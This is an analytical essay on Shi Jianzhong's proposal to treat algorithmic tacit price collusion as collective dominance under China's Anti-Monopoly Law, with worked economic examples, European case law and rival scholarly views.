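# Shi Jianzhong on algorithmic tacit collusion and collective dominance

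## Why pricing algorithms are hard to reach under Chinese competition law

In 2020 the Chinese competition lawyer Shi Jianzhong proposed a way to apply China's competition law to pricing algorithms that keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The competition authority would treat the owners as jointly holding a dominant market position, known as collective dominance, and could then penalise them for abusing it, for example by charging unfairly high prices.

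Shi teaches competition law at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. According to CUPL's *SHI Jianzhong* (2024), a profile dated December 2024, Shi has been a professor there since 2003 and a vice president since 2015, and so held both posts when the article appeared in *China Legal Science*. The profile also lists Shi as a member of the expert group that advises the State Council's Anti-monopoly Committee and of an expert group for amending the Anti-Monopoly Law (AML), in force since 2008, so the proposal came from someone close to the drafting of the law.

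Officials still treat the problem as unsolved. Wang Shizhong of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority since 2018, said on 2 December 2026 that algorithmic collusion was among the new kinds of conduct that need more legal research, according to Legal Daily's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026).

### Collusion without an agreement

Rivals collude when they jointly hold prices above the competitive level. Jiao and Song (2021) distinguish explicit from tacit collusion in *数字时代共同市场支配地位的认定标准*, a study of how to identify collective dominance in the digital age. In explicit collusion, firms contact each other or exchange information, so an investigator may find direct evidence, such as an email or a record of a meeting. In tacit collusion, firms coordinate without an identifiable agreement or contact, by watching and responding to each other. Tacit collusion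 mostly occurs in oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers.

Two sellers might both keep charging a high price without communicating, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each earns 50 a period while both charge the high price. If one undercuts the other, it wins all the customers and earns 100 a period until the other notices. The other then cuts its own price, and both earn 0 after that. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next period, which is close to 1 for a patient seller, and let k be the number of periods the other seller takes to notice.

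Keeping the high price is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 100 in each of the first k periods and nothing afterwards, or 100(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). The high price therefore holds when 50 ≥ 100(1 − δ^k), that is, when

δ^k ≥ 1/2.

For sellers to keep the high price, δ has to be at least 0.5 if a rival notices undercutting after one period, about 0.79 if it takes three periods, and about 0.98 if it takes thirty. For two sellers with a δ of 0.7, staying at the high price is worth about 167 each. Undercutting brings 100 if the rival notices after one period and 219 if it takes three, so they hold the price in the first case and undercut in the second only because detection is slower.

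This simplified calculation assumes that a price war never ends and that a rival never mistakes a fall in demand for a price cut. It also does not explain how the sellers reach the high price, which is where talking to each other would help them most. But once they reach it, the condition for sustaining it is the same for a cartel as for two sellers who have never spoken, and customers pay the same price.

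Software matters because it shortens k. In *算法合谋、“协议”界定与司法实践*, a policy brief on algorithmic collusion and the legal meaning of "agreement", Xu (2025) argues that automatic monitoring lets a firm watch many rivals at once, and automatic repricing lets it respond quickly to a price cut, so the cut earns little. Jiao and Song add that firms with such tools may move their prices together even where the market is not concentrated.

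The calculation partly supports that claim. When n equal sellers share the same total profit, each has more to gain from undercutting as n grows, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers who notice a cut after one period need a δ of 0.8, almost the same as two sellers who take three periods to notice. Faster detection can therefore offset a larger number of sellers, but the number still matters, since twenty sellers need a δ of 0.95 even when they notice after one period.

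### Four uses of a pricing algorithm

"Algorithmic collusion" covers different arrangements, and competition law can already deal with some of them. Yang's *The Algorithmic Collusion Dilemma in the Framework of Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025) sorts them into four types, drawing on the work of competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

The simplest kind of algorithmic collusion is the "messenger", in which people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace did this in the Topkins case of 2015, which Yang calls the first algorithmic collusion case in the world, and the US Justice Department obtained a plea agreement. The offence is the agreement between the sellers. The software makes the cartel run more smoothly but adds little to the legal question.

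In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals hand their pricing to the same outside supplier, the hub. Yang counts this as explicit collusion. Xu discusses it too, but describes algorithmic collusion in general as involving neither agreement nor communication. Which description fits probably depends on the facts. A lawyer can call the arrangement an agreement if each client signed up knowing that its rivals had done so and expecting the supplier to align their prices, but may not be able to if each simply bought a good product. Yang mentions a suit over Las Vegas hotel prices, filed in 2023, which the court dismissed because parallel conduct was not enough to infer an agreement without further evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors".

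Other firms use software to predict and match their rivals' prices. Each firm writes or buys its own program, which collects rivals' public prices and follows them according to a rule the firm has chosen. The firms do not need to sign anything or contact each other. Yang notes that where a few sellers dominate, the leader's price tends to become the benchmark for the rest. The collusion is tacit, but someone at each following firm still decided to match the leader's price and not undercut it.

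A self-learning pricing algorithm may not involve even that decision. The owner gives the program a goal, usually profit, and the program finds a pricing strategy by trial and error. In economists' simulations, such programs have learned to keep prices high. Yang writes that some owners may not know their prices have aligned with their competitors', and an outsider inspecting the program will have trouble seeing why it sets the prices it does.

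Li (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, sorted twelve American and European cases into the same four types. Seven involved messengers, four involved hubs, one involved prediction, and none involved a self-learning algorithm. These counts are weak evidence of how often each type occurs, because they include only cases that reached an authority or a court, and those are more likely to be cases where someone left evidence of an agreement. One would expect to find no self-learning cases if such collusion did not happen, but also if it happened and nobody had the legal means to bring a case.

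### The monopoly agreement and the missing communication

The more obvious of the AML's two routes against high prices is its ban on monopoly agreements. Article 16 of the current AML (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反垄断法*, 2022) defines these as agreements, decisions "or other concerted practices" that exclude or restrict competition. Article 17 bans agreements between competitors that fix or change prices, limit output or divide markets, among other things. A firm that makes and carries out such an agreement loses its unlawful gains and pays a fine of 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales.

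All three forms rest on what Chinese lawyers call communication of intent (意思联络), some contact through which each firm learns what the others mean to do. When there is a contract or a trade association decision, the document proves the contact. Concerted practice covers cases without a document. Jiao and Song describe it as a sort of catch-all, and it is the natural place to look for tacit collusion, but the firms must still have reached some common understanding. SAMR's interim rules on monopoly agreements, which applied when Jiao and Song wrote, therefore treated communication of intentions or exchange of information between the firms as an important factor.

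Firms rarely leave direct proof of a common understanding, so the authority usually infers one from the circumstances and lets the firms offer another explanation, such as a shared rise in costs. Jiao and Song argue that an algorithm adds a step to this inference. The authority used to reason directly from the firm to the concerted practice, but now it has to reason from the firm to the algorithm and then from the algorithm to the concerted practice, and the firm can dispute each step. *算法时代垄断协同行为认定理论的完善*, an article on the theory of concerted practice, finds a similar difficulty. It adds that firms using algorithms exchange less information in any recognisable form and their intentions are harder to see, so it becomes doubtful whether they are responsible for the result.

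The difficulty depends on the kind of software. If a firm's program matches rivals' prices, an investigator may at least find the matching rule and ask who wrote it. The rule proves only that the firm chose to respond to public prices, which any seller may do alone, so the authority needs more evidence. With self-learning software, there is no message to seize, and the owner may have given no instruction except to maximise profit, as a seller in a perfectly competitive market would. The AML allows the authority to reduce or waive the penalty of a firm that reports its own agreement and hands over important evidence, but the owner may not know of any coordination to report.

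Yang's definitions run into this problem. Yang distinguishes tacit collusion from "unconscious parallel behavior" because in tacit collusion the firms' conduct reveals an intention to conspire. Firms whose self-learning programs have settled on a high price without their knowledge have no such intention, so under that definition their conduct should be lawful. Yang still classes them as tacit colluders. This is understandable because the effect on buyers is the same, but a court that has to find communication of intent cannot rely on the effect alone.

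The 2022 amendment to the AML addressed algorithms but did not change this requirement. The new Article 9 forbids firms from using data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules to engage in monopolistic conduct that the AML prohibits, so an authority that invokes it must still show one of the prohibited kinds of conduct. The new Article 19 forbids a firm from organising a monopoly agreement among others or giving them substantial help in reaching one. Authorities can use it against a supplier that acts as a hub, but only if the supplier's clients have an agreement for it to organise or assist.

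### Dominance, which needs no agreement

The second route is the ban on abuse of dominance, which does not require proof that firms communicated their intent. Article 22 defines a dominant position as the ability to control prices, quantities or other trading terms in a market, or to block or affect the entry of other firms. The article forbids only the abuse of such a position, and the first abuse it lists is selling at unfairly high prices. The fine is again 1 to 10 per cent of the previous year's sales.

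The obstacle is establishing dominance. Under Article 23, the authority must weigh a firm's market share, its control over sales or supply markets, its money and technology, how far others depend on it and how hard entry is. Tacit collusion usually involves several firms of comparable size, none of which could keep the price up alone, so each firm assessed individually will often not be dominant.

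The AML does contain a rule that adds firms together. Under Article 24 the authority may presume dominance when

- one firm has at least 1/2 of the relevant market;
- two firms together have at least 2/3;
- three firms together have at least 3/4.

Two sellers with 40 and 30 per cent of the market hold 70 per cent between them and meet the two-firm test, though neither would meet the single-firm test. The two-firm and three-firm presumptions do not cover a firm with less than a tenth of the market, and a firm can rebut the presumption with evidence that it is not dominant.

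When Shi wrote, this rule was Article 19, and the literature of the time cites it by that number. The Standing Committee's 2022 amending decision (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国反垄断法》的决定*) renumbered it by inserting four articles ahead of it and splitting another in two. The present Article 19 is a different provision, on organising or helping a monopoly agreement.

The AML does not use the term "collective dominance", which comes from European Union law. Jiao and Song observe that the presumption is the main provision that bears on it, and they criticise it for relying only on market shares. The presumption also covers at most three firms. Five sellers with a fifth of the market each fall outside it, because the largest three together have only 60 per cent. The authority would have to establish their dominance from the general factors in Article 23.

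## Shi's case for extending collective dominance to algorithms

CUPL translates the title of Shi's 2020 article as *Expanding the Application of the Collective Dominance Institution to the Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*. "Expanding" suggests that an existing rule could cover algorithms if lawyers applied it more broadly. Jiao and Song credit Shi with the underlying premise that widespread use of algorithms changes the market conditions that bear on the risk of collusion, and so makes the elements of collective dominance simpler and easier to satisfy. They attribute no other specific claim to the article. This section draws the other steps of the argument from European judgments, other Chinese scholars and worked examples, and Shi may have argued them differently.

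### Why collective dominance is a candidate

Under collective dominance, once the authority has shown that several independent firms act as a unit, it can ask the same questions about them as it would about a single large firm, namely whether together they can hold prices above the competitive level and whether they have abused that power.

Extending collective dominance to algorithms changes what the authority has to prove. Jiao and Song describe a concerted practice as the product of the firms' will alone, whereas collective dominance depends partly on outside conditions, which are easier to prove. Suppose two online retailers' programs keep the price of the same kettle at 200 yuan. An investigator would look for some contact between the retailers in a monopoly agreement case, but could start with sales shares, price records and how quickly each program reacts to the other in a collective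 dominance case. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Intellectual Property and Competition Law* also lists lower evidential requirements as an advantage of using collective dominance against algorithmic tacit collusion, but describes the Chinese provisions as vaguer than the European ones.

*算法共谋的反垄断法规制挑战与对策*, an article on the challenges of regulating algorithmic collusion, proposes that the rules on monopoly agreements continue to govern cases with communication of intent and a clear agreement. In cases without communication, or without a provable agreement, the authority would use collective dominance and pursue the conduct as an abuse. It could therefore also use this route when it suspects a secret cartel but lacks the evidence to prove one.

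Merger control cannot fill the gap. An authority reviewing a merger can consider its "coordinated effects", meaning whether the deal would make it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. But Jiao and Song point out that this question arises only when firms merge. If four sellers each install pricing software and stay independent, there is no merger to review, even if their prices then rise together.

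### The European doctrine

Jiao and Song write that the EU adopted collective dominance because requiring communication of intent for monopoly agreements was too demanding, and that US antitrust law has no equivalent. The EU treaty provision on abuse, now Article 102, refers to a dominant position held by "one or more undertakings", and the courts have interpreted "more" case by case.

The early judgments relied on fairly visible links. In *Flat Glass* (1992), the court held that independent firms could be dominant together if economic links united them, for example if agreements or licences gave them a shared technological lead. Two sellers whose programs merely read each other's public prices have no such link. In *Gencor* (1999), a merger case, the court accepted that "economic links" could also include the interdependence of firms in an oligopoly, where each firm's best price depends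 on how it expects the others to respond.

In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the Court of Justice applied the wider view in an abuse case. It asked whether the firms presented themselves or acted on the market as a collective entity, and what connected them. It held that an agreement was not essential, because other connecting factors could be enough after an economic assessment, particularly of the market's structure. An agreement also did not automatically prove collective dominance, since its effect depended on its terms and how the firms carried it out. Extending collective dominance to algorithms could build on this reasoning by treating the programs' responses to each other as a connecting factor.

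The facts of that case support the extension less than the judgment's wording does. The shipping lines belonged to a liner conference, a group that agreed on common freight rates, so the Court was dealing with an actual agreement. The abuse also involved excluding a competitor, partly through cut-price sailings on dates close to the competitor's own. The Court therefore did not decide whether firms with no agreement could break the law just by keeping prices high. How much market structure can prove is also disputed. Jiao and Song cite Jurian Langer, who in 1999 read the European cases as requiring a special relationship between the firms in addition to an oligopolistic market. On Langer's reading, an authority might need to find something like cross-shareholdings as well as programs that respond to one another.

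The most detailed test comes from *Airtours* (2002). Airtours, a British tour operator, wanted to buy its competitor First Choice, which would have reduced the number of large operators from four to three. The European Commission blocked the deal in 1999. It reasoned that it did not have to show that the remaining operators would behave like a cartel, if their interdependence made it rational for each to restrict output. The EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision and required three conditions for collective dominance:

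- each firm can observe the others precisely and quickly enough to check that they are keeping to the common policy;
- the firms can retaliate against one that departs from the policy, so each has a reason to keep to it;
- competitors, possible entrants and customers cannot undo the result.

Jiao and Song caution that the standards from merger cases cannot apply in full to abuse cases. A merger authority predicts what firms will be able to do, while an authority investigating an abuse has to explain what they have already done. In 2005 the same court nevertheless used the three conditions in *Piau*, an abuse case about the rules for football agents. The conditions are a reasonable way to check Shi's premise, since software could affect each of them.

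### Software and the three *Airtours* conditions

Software makes the biggest difference to transparency. An employee might check a few hundred competing products each week, but a program can check thousands every few minutes. HKU Business School's *算法定价对竞争的潜在负面影响*, an essay on how algorithmic pricing might harm competition, reports that sellers' software can adjust prices within milliseconds. It also reports, citing the Chinese news site Sohu, that online retailers such as JD use algorithms to adjust the prices of 80 per cent of their non-promotional goods.

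The program can still read only what the competitor makes visible. If a retailer displays a price of 200 yuan but sends some customers a 30-yuan coupon, a competing program that reads the public page will miss the discount. A similar problem arose in *Airtours*, where the supposed common policy concerned capacity, the number of holidays each operator put on sale. The court was not persuaded that the operators could follow one another's capacity plans well enough, and software that collected published prices would not have solved this. An authority would therefore have to specify what the firms were coordinating on, such as list prices, discounts or quantities, and show that their programs could observe it.

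Retaliation also becomes faster, and it does not have to be a price war. The HKU Business School essay describes a strategy in which each firm keeps its price high until a competitor cuts, then immediately matches the cut. Suppose two sellers each sell 500 phone chargers a day at 100 yuan, and each charger costs them 60 yuan. Each makes a daily profit of 20,000 yuan. If one cuts its price to 90 yuan and takes every customer, its daily profit rises to 30,000 yuan. Once the other matches the cut, they split the customers again and each seller's daily profit is 15,000 yuan, less than before the cut.

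Suppose prices then stay at 90 until the end of a thirty-day month. If the competitor takes t days to match, undercutting pays when

10,000t > 5,000(30 − t),

that is, when t is more than 10 days. A competitor who takes twenty days leaves the undercutter 150,000 yuan better off over the month. One whose program takes ten minutes leaves it about 150,000 yuan worse off, because the extra profit before the match is only about 70 yuan. A seller that understands this has little reason to cut its price in the first place.

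Sellers also match price cuts when they compete, and buyers benefit from the lower prices. Evidence that programs match quickly therefore does not, on its own, show that prices started above the competitive level. An authority would need to examine what happens before and after a cut, for example whether the programs return together to 100 yuan once the undercutter abandons the cut.

The third condition depends much less on software. If the charger sellers raise their price to 120 yuan, a manufacturer may open its own online shop and sell at 80, or a large buyer may offer one of the sellers a big order in return for a secret discount. Fast matching may discourage a new seller from entering with lower prices, since the existing sellers will respond before it has won many customers. But the new seller can buy pricing software too, and customers can use price-comparison tools. Jiao and Song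 note that network effects and customer lock-in make large platforms hard to challenge. Those barriers come from the platforms' users and services and would remain if people set prices by hand.

Shi's premise therefore looks strongest for transparency and retaliation in markets with public prices and similar products. It looks weaker for outside competition, which an authority would still have to analyze much as it would in any other dominance case.

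### Two sellers and four sellers

The extension matters less in markets where China's market-share presumption already applies. The two sellers with 40 and 30 per cent meet the two-firm test, so the authority can presume that they are dominant without mentioning their software. Their algorithms would matter mainly if the sellers tried to rebut the presumption by showing that they competed. The authority could then use their price records to show that neither gained from a discount because the other matched it immediately.

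If four sellers each hold 22 per cent of the market and several small firms share the remaining 12 per cent, the presumption does not apply, even though the four together control 88 per cent of sales. Any two of the four hold 44 per cent, below the two-firm threshold of two-thirds, and any three hold 66 per cent, below the three-firm threshold of 75 per cent.

If four sellers each hold 25 per cent of the market, any three hold exactly 75 per cent, so the authority can presume that three of them are dominant. The statute has no presumption covering all four. Any market-share rule needs a limit, but this one would separate firms that may use the same software and charge the same price.

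For the four sellers with 22 per cent each, the authority would have to prove collective dominance from other evidence. When Shi wrote, SAMR's interim rules on abuse of dominance already listed extra factors for such cases. Jiao and Song say these include market structure, transparency, product similarity and consistency of the firms' conduct, and complain that the rules did not rank or weight them. An authority applying Shi's premise could use the software's access to competitors' prices as evidence on transparency, and its responses to price changes as evidence on consistency. The authority would need separate proof of the number of sellers and the similarity of their products.

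Suppose the four sell identical chargers for 100 yuan. Their costs fall from 60 to 50 yuan, but the price stays at 100 for six months. Twice, one seller cuts its price to 95, the others match it within minutes, and all four are back at 100 by the next day. This would be better evidence of coordination than four prices that rise together after a common increase in costs, because competition could also produce that price rise. Even then, if the small firms can quickly double their market share from 12 to 24 per cent by charging less, the large sellers may not be able to keep charging 100.

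The number of large sellers also matters. Each seller has more to gain from undercutting when there are four than when there are two, so an authority should expect to need more evidence of collective dominance among four, even when their software is equally fast.

Jiao and Song argue that algorithms can matter even without an oligopoly, and cite a complaint in India about pricing by Uber and Ola. The example is weak because these were the country's two largest ride-hailing platforms. The complaint also alleged that drivers colluded through the platforms' pricing, which is closer to a hub-and-spoke arrangement than to independent programs learning to keep prices high. India's Supreme Court rejected the complaint in December 2020.

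The most direct way for China to cover the four-seller market reliably would be to adopt a general test for collective dominance that was not limited to three firms. Regulators could also specify how much weight to give the programs' responses to one another. Legislators were not moving in that direction when Shi's article appeared. Jiao and Song observe that SAMR's draft amendment of the AML, published in early 2020, left the provisions on collective dominance unchanged.

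### Abuse, defences and responsibility

If the authority found the four sellers collectively dominant, it would still have to identify an abuse, most obviously an unfairly high price. The European cases are of limited help here. *Airtours* involved no abuse, since the Commission was reviewing a merger, and the shipping lines in *Compagnie Maritime Belge* had tried to exclude a competitor. If the authority punished firms for the high price itself, the price would help to show both that they had market power and that they had misused it.

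In their defence, the firms could say that their prices moved together because they faced the same costs or the same change in demand, and their software records might support this. They could also say that each program had found its price independently. Jiao and Song suggest that identical prices reached by algorithms after many rounds of rational interaction may show that the firms did not collude. That would be a strong answer to a charge of making a monopoly agreement, but a weaker one under collective dominance, which does not require an agreement. Jiao and Song add that the effect on the market is essentially the same either way.

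When an owner lacks control over self-learning software, it is less clear who should be responsible for collusion. Li, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, would hold the firm that deploys the algorithm responsible. Huang (2023), in *数字经济时代算法共谋的反垄断法规制*, an article on regulating algorithmic collusion in the digital economy, would also hold designers responsible if they were at fault, and would blame users who took no active precautions against collusion. Collective dominance fits the seller, which charges the price and receives the profit, better than it fits a software designer with no share of the charger market. The authority would probably need another legal basis to penalise the designer, even if it could show that the designer had made coordination easier.

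## The replies of Chinese antitrust scholars

Chinese scholars disagree about which part of the AML should deal with algorithmic tacit collusion, and about whether the law should change. Some accept collective dominance but want a stricter test for it. Others would widen the concept of concerted practice, and still others would use both routes in a fixed order. Zhao Xiaomeng (2024) would not extend the law in either direction.

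Few Chinese antitrust scholars answer Shi directly. Jiao and Song cite Shi's 2020 article twice, once for the premise that algorithms make collective dominance easier to establish and once in a survey of Chinese research. They complain that this research lists relevant factors, such as transparency, similar products and credible punishment, without explaining how they relate to one another.

The survey also lists an article by Zhang Chenying, in the same issue of *China Legal Science* as Shi's, on the theory of collective dominance and the structure of its rules. Zhang was then an associate professor at Tsinghua University, according to the byline of Zhang's *Antitrust Regulation in the Digital Economy* (2020). Jiao and Song trace Chinese work on the subject to 2007 but say it became active only after 2016, so the debate was still fairly new when Shi and Zhang wrote.

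### A stricter test for collective dominance

Jiao and Song want the authority to show first that the firms act collectively, and only then that they are dominant. Their test has four elements:

1. The market setting, or economic links between the firms, favour lasting parallel conduct.
2. The firms behave towards outsiders as a single entity.
3. The firms share an awareness that their parallel conduct restricts competition.
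4. Competitors, trading partners and consumers cannot keep the group in check.

The first two elements establish that the firms are a collective. The test's main attraction is that the authority goes no further if they are not met. Two firms with 70 per cent of a market between them would not be found collectively dominant if they compete fiercely with each other.

The second element does not require identical conduct. Firms have different costs and margins, and if the law applied only to identical prices, they could escape it by keeping small differences. Suppose one retailer sells a printer for 800 yuan and another for 820, and each raises its price by 5 per cent whenever the other does. The two retailers could count as one entity even if they still competed on delivery times.

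Much of this overlaps with *Airtours*. Transparency comes under the first element, the ability to retaliate helps to prove the third, and the reactions of outsiders are the fourth. The requirement of shared awareness makes the test more demanding. *Theoretical Evolution and Development of the Collective Dominance* (2022), the study in the Max Planck Institute's list, favours this route because it needs less evidence, but an awareness requirement would restore some of the evidentiary burden. The study also criticises scholars for concentrating on how to establish dominance and neglecting how to identify an abuse. This criticism applies to Jiao and Song's test, which ends once the authority has shown dominance.

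Jiao and Song think that software can satisfy the first element even without an oligopoly when most firms in a market use the same or similar algorithms, because these draw the firms together and weaken competition between them. They accept that barriers to entry in such a market may be low. But low barriers make the fourth and last element hard to meet. If forty small sellers use the same program and raise their prices by a fifth, anyone who can open an online shop cheaply has a reason to undercut them.

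Jiao and Song say that economic links, the alternative to a suitable market setting, are common in the digital economy. They cite a count of 168 acquisitions by Google, 71 by Facebook and 60 by Amazon between 2008 and 2018, from a report that the consultancy Lear wrote for the British competition authority. These figures show that each company grew by buying others, but they provide little evidence of the links between Google, Facebook and Amazon that a finding of collective dominance would need.

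*平台经济中纵向共同滥用市场支配地位行为的竞争法规制* (2025) instead applies collective dominance to a platform and the stronger merchants that sell on it. The platform may have the market power while a merchant carries out the abuse, so neither alone fits the usual rule. The article considers the AML's presumption too vague for such cases and calls for an independent rule on collective abuse. Such a rule might also help with competing sellers, if its drafters did not limit it to three firms.

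### Whether software can supply the awareness

For Jiao and Song, awareness means that each firm realises its conduct may restrict competition and the firms nevertheless keep following one another. One changes its price, another follows, and the first adjusts again. If the responses go only one way, Jiao and Song treat the conduct as unconscious parallelism, which is lawful. An authority can prove awareness by showing that the firms have an effective way to monitor one another and punish a firm that deviates.

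An owner who tells a program to match every price cut within ten minutes knows how it will respond. The test is harder to apply to a self-learning program. Suppose two programs have each learned to answer a price cut with a week of low prices and then return to the old price. The price records show both monitoring and punishment, which should be enough under Jiao and Song's rule of proof. But their definition depends on what the firms realise, and both owners may be unaware of the pattern. Jiao and Song describe a self-learning algorithm as rather like an independent business, but do not explain when its responses count as its owner's awareness.

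Liu (2023), in *人工智能时代反垄断法的挑战*, on the challenges that artificial intelligence poses for competition law, suggests closing this gap by letting an authority interpret a firm's neglect of a collusive outcome as anticompetitive intent. The owner would then have a duty to check what the program was doing. A large platform with its own data scientists could probably do this, but a shopkeeper who rents pricing software by the month might not know what to look for. An authority could also send the owners their price records and treat them as aware from that day, though it could then penalise only what happened afterwards.

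The requirement that the firms follow each other creates a separate difficulty. Suppose sellers A and B each pay 20 yuan for an item, and buyers take 100 − p items a day at price p. B's program instantly matches whatever A charges, and A never responds to B. They share the sales equally, so A earns

(p − 20)(100 − p)/2,

which is highest at a price of 60 yuan. That is the price a monopolist would choose, and each seller earns 800 yuan a day.

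B follows A, but A does not follow B, so the conduct looks lawful under the definition. Yet A's owner may know that undercutting is pointless because B will match any cut. B also monitors A and makes price cuts unprofitable, which Jiao and Song would accept as proof of awareness. Their test would work better if it depended on whether each owner understood how the programs affected prices, rather than on whether both programs follow.

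### The Uber and Ola complaint

Jiao and Song use the Uber and Ola complaint as their example of algorithms causing harm without an oligopoly. They write that India's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal in the case, but the Court had already decided that appeal on 15 December 2020, more than five weeks before the journal received their article.

Nariman (2020) recounts the case in the Court's judgment, *Samir Agrawal versus Competition Commission of India & Ors*. Samir Agrawal, a lawyer, complained to the Competition Commission of India in August 2018, arguing that drivers who would otherwise compete had to accept fares set by each platform's algorithm, so the apps worked like a trade association running a cartel. The Commission closed the case that November. It found no agreement among the drivers to let the platforms coordinate their prices, and noted that fares varied between riders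 and trips.

An appeal tribunal dismissed Agrawal's challenge in May 2020, partly because Agrawal had not personally suffered any injury. The Supreme Court disagreed with the tribunal about who could bring a complaint, but left in place the finding that there was no cartel.

Agrawal did not allege that Uber and Ola had colluded with each other, so nobody examined whether the two platforms' fares moved together. The Commission said that Indian law recognises dominance by one enterprise or one group, but not collective dominance. The tribunal refused to add the two platforms together because they were not operating as a joint venture or a group. The case is a better example of the gap that Shi wants to fill, because even if someone had shown that Uber and Ola's programs kept fares high together, the Commission's reading of the law would have prevented it from treating them as jointly dominant.

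### A wider concept of concerted practice

Fang Dianhui would treat algorithms under the rules on monopoly agreements. In *算法时代垄断协同行为认定理论的完善*, the article on the theory of concerted practice, Fang proposes that the authority presume an exchange of information when a firm knew, or could foresee, the relevant information of other firms. The firm could rebut the presumption with evidence. Fang does not mention Shi in the abstract, but the proposal is an alternative to Shi's because it removes much of the difficulty of proof that makes collective dominance attractive.

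One advantage is that a concerted practice does not require market power. If thirty sellers, each with about 3 per cent of a market, coordinate through software, the authority will struggle to show that they are dominant, but it could still pursue them for a monopoly agreement. It would also avoid arguing about whether a high price was unfair.

But the presumption would catch much normal business. Anyone who sells online can foresee competitors' prices by looking at their websites, and a seller whose program reads those sites every hour could hardly deny knowing them. The authority would still need to show parallel conduct, but the presumption would apply equally to firms that had communicated and firms that had only looked at public prices.

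Fang would also strengthen a firm's duty to distance itself publicly from collusion. Fu (2025) describes an example from European law in *人工智能时代平台算法滥用行为及其反垄断规制*, an article on the abuse of platform algorithms. In August 2009 the Lithuanian travel-booking platform E-turas sent its travel agencies a message capping discounts at 3 per cent, and none of them objected. In Fu's account, the EU court treated the agencies' failure to distance themselves as participation in the collusion. The agencies had received a message that they could reject, but when two programs only read each other's public prices, it is hard to say what the owners should distance themselves from, or how they could do so without changing their prices.

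The most useful part of Fang's proposal is probably the search for "artificial" factors in how firms design and run their software. Investigators would look for settings chosen to make the market more transparent or the firms' conduct more alike. A firm might, for example, publish its planned prices in a form that only competitors' programs would read, or set its own program never to cut a price first. Such choices link the owner's intention to the result. They would help to prove a concerted practice, and could also show the awareness that Jiao and Song require. But an investigator would find none of them in a self-learning program whose owner gave it public data and set it to maximise profit.

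Fu would also count the designers and users of algorithms as possible parties to a monopoly agreement. A designer would be liable for building collusion into a program, or for doing nothing after learning that it was colluding. This would cover the software suppliers that collective dominance largely misses. Fu's 25 references do not include Shi's article, but Fu raises a problem for the dominance route. Fu argues that power in platform markets depends more on data, user traffic and algorithms than on market share, so an authority will find it hard to establish dominance from shares.

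Yang and Xu, both writing in 2025, also stay close to the idea of an agreement. Yang wants to clarify the intention behind algorithmic collusion and the concept of an algorithmic agreement. Yang's account of the characteristics and types of algorithmic collusion draws on Li, Huang and other Chinese scholars, but not on Shi. Xu suggests that authorities look for tacit conduct between firms, joint boycotts, information sharing and coordination, and standardisation and certification. Most of these involve firms dealing with one another, so looking for them would help an authority uncover a hidden agreement, but would help less against programs whose owners have had no contact.

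### Both routes, in a fixed order

In *寡头市场协同行为的反垄断法应对*, an article on concerted practices in oligopoly markets, Guo (2024) proposes keeping monopoly agreements as the main route and using collective dominance as a supplement. The abstract covers oligopolies in general and mentions neither Shi nor algorithms.

Guo treats a concerted practice as collusion for which the authority has no direct evidence of clear and specific communication. If the firms acted in parallel, the authority can infer a concerted practice from some communication between them, market conditions typical of an oligopoly, and the lack of a reasonable explanation for their conduct. If they did not, an exchange of information can itself be a concerted practice. Guo also covers collective dominance because joint abuse by oligopolists has much in common with concerted practice.

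This order has practical advantages. In a monopoly agreement case, the authority does not have to prove the firms are dominant, and it can offer leniency to a firm that reports the others. Jiao and Song favour collective dominance, but they also say an authority need not use it where the firms have a restrictive agreement or concerted practice, because the AML already bans these as monopoly agreements.

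For software, though, Guo's order settles less than it seems to, because Guo still requires some communication before parallel conduct becomes a concerted practice. Two self-learning programs whose owners have never been in contact would fall outside the main route, so the supplement would have to cover the cases that Shi wrote about. *算法共谋的反垄断法规制挑战与对策* also assigns cases without provable communication to collective dominance. Under either scheme, the authority would still need a workable test for collective dominance.

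### Leaving the law as it is

*算法默示合谋反垄断规制理念的反思与回正* (Zhao 2024) criticises calls for stronger regulation. Zhao accepts that economists have shown algorithms can produce prices above the competitive level without communication, but objects to what other scholars infer from this. Economists may use "collusion" for a result, such as a lasting high price, while what matters in competition law is how the firms reached it. Zhao places tacit collusion between independent conduct and a monopoly agreement, regards its outcome as legally neutral, and holds that only plus factors would justify intervention.

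Zhao makes a similar argument about the software. Algorithms provide technical conditions that help tacit collusion, but the collusion works the same way as before and does not necessarily cause new harm, so the law should keep its existing approach. This has the merit of treating people and programs alike. If two shopkeepers may lawfully watch each other's prices and keep their own high, it is not obvious why buying software to do the watching should make this unlawful.

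Zhao aims this argument at scholars who would widen the concept of a monopoly agreement, such as Fang, whom Zhao cites. Zhao's forty references do not include Shi, Zhang Chenying, or Jiao and Song. Zhao's conclusion that competition law should not widen its scope in response to algorithmic tacit collusion would still rule out Shi's proposal.

The neutrality argument is weaker under the AML's ban on unfairly high prices by a dominant firm, because there a high price can itself be the offence. Shi's supporters can therefore say that they only want to apply the same rule to several firms that together have the power of one dominant firm. Zhao could reply that the authority must first justify treating independent firms as one, and that parallel prices do not justify it. Jiao and Song would agree, which is why they ask for evidence of awareness. In practice, their requirement would work much like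 a plus factor.

Zhao is right that the mechanism has not changed, but this does not fully support Zhao's conclusion, because an unchanged mechanism can do more harm if it works in more markets. In the calculation in the first section, software did not change the formula but shortened the time a seller takes to notice a price cut. Suppose there are a hundred markets with two sellers each, and that δ, the sellers' patience, is spread evenly across them between 0.4 and 1. If sellers take three periods to notice a cut, the high price can hold in about 34 of these markets. If they take one period, it can hold in about 83. These figures do not estimate actual harm, because the sellers still have to reach the high price.

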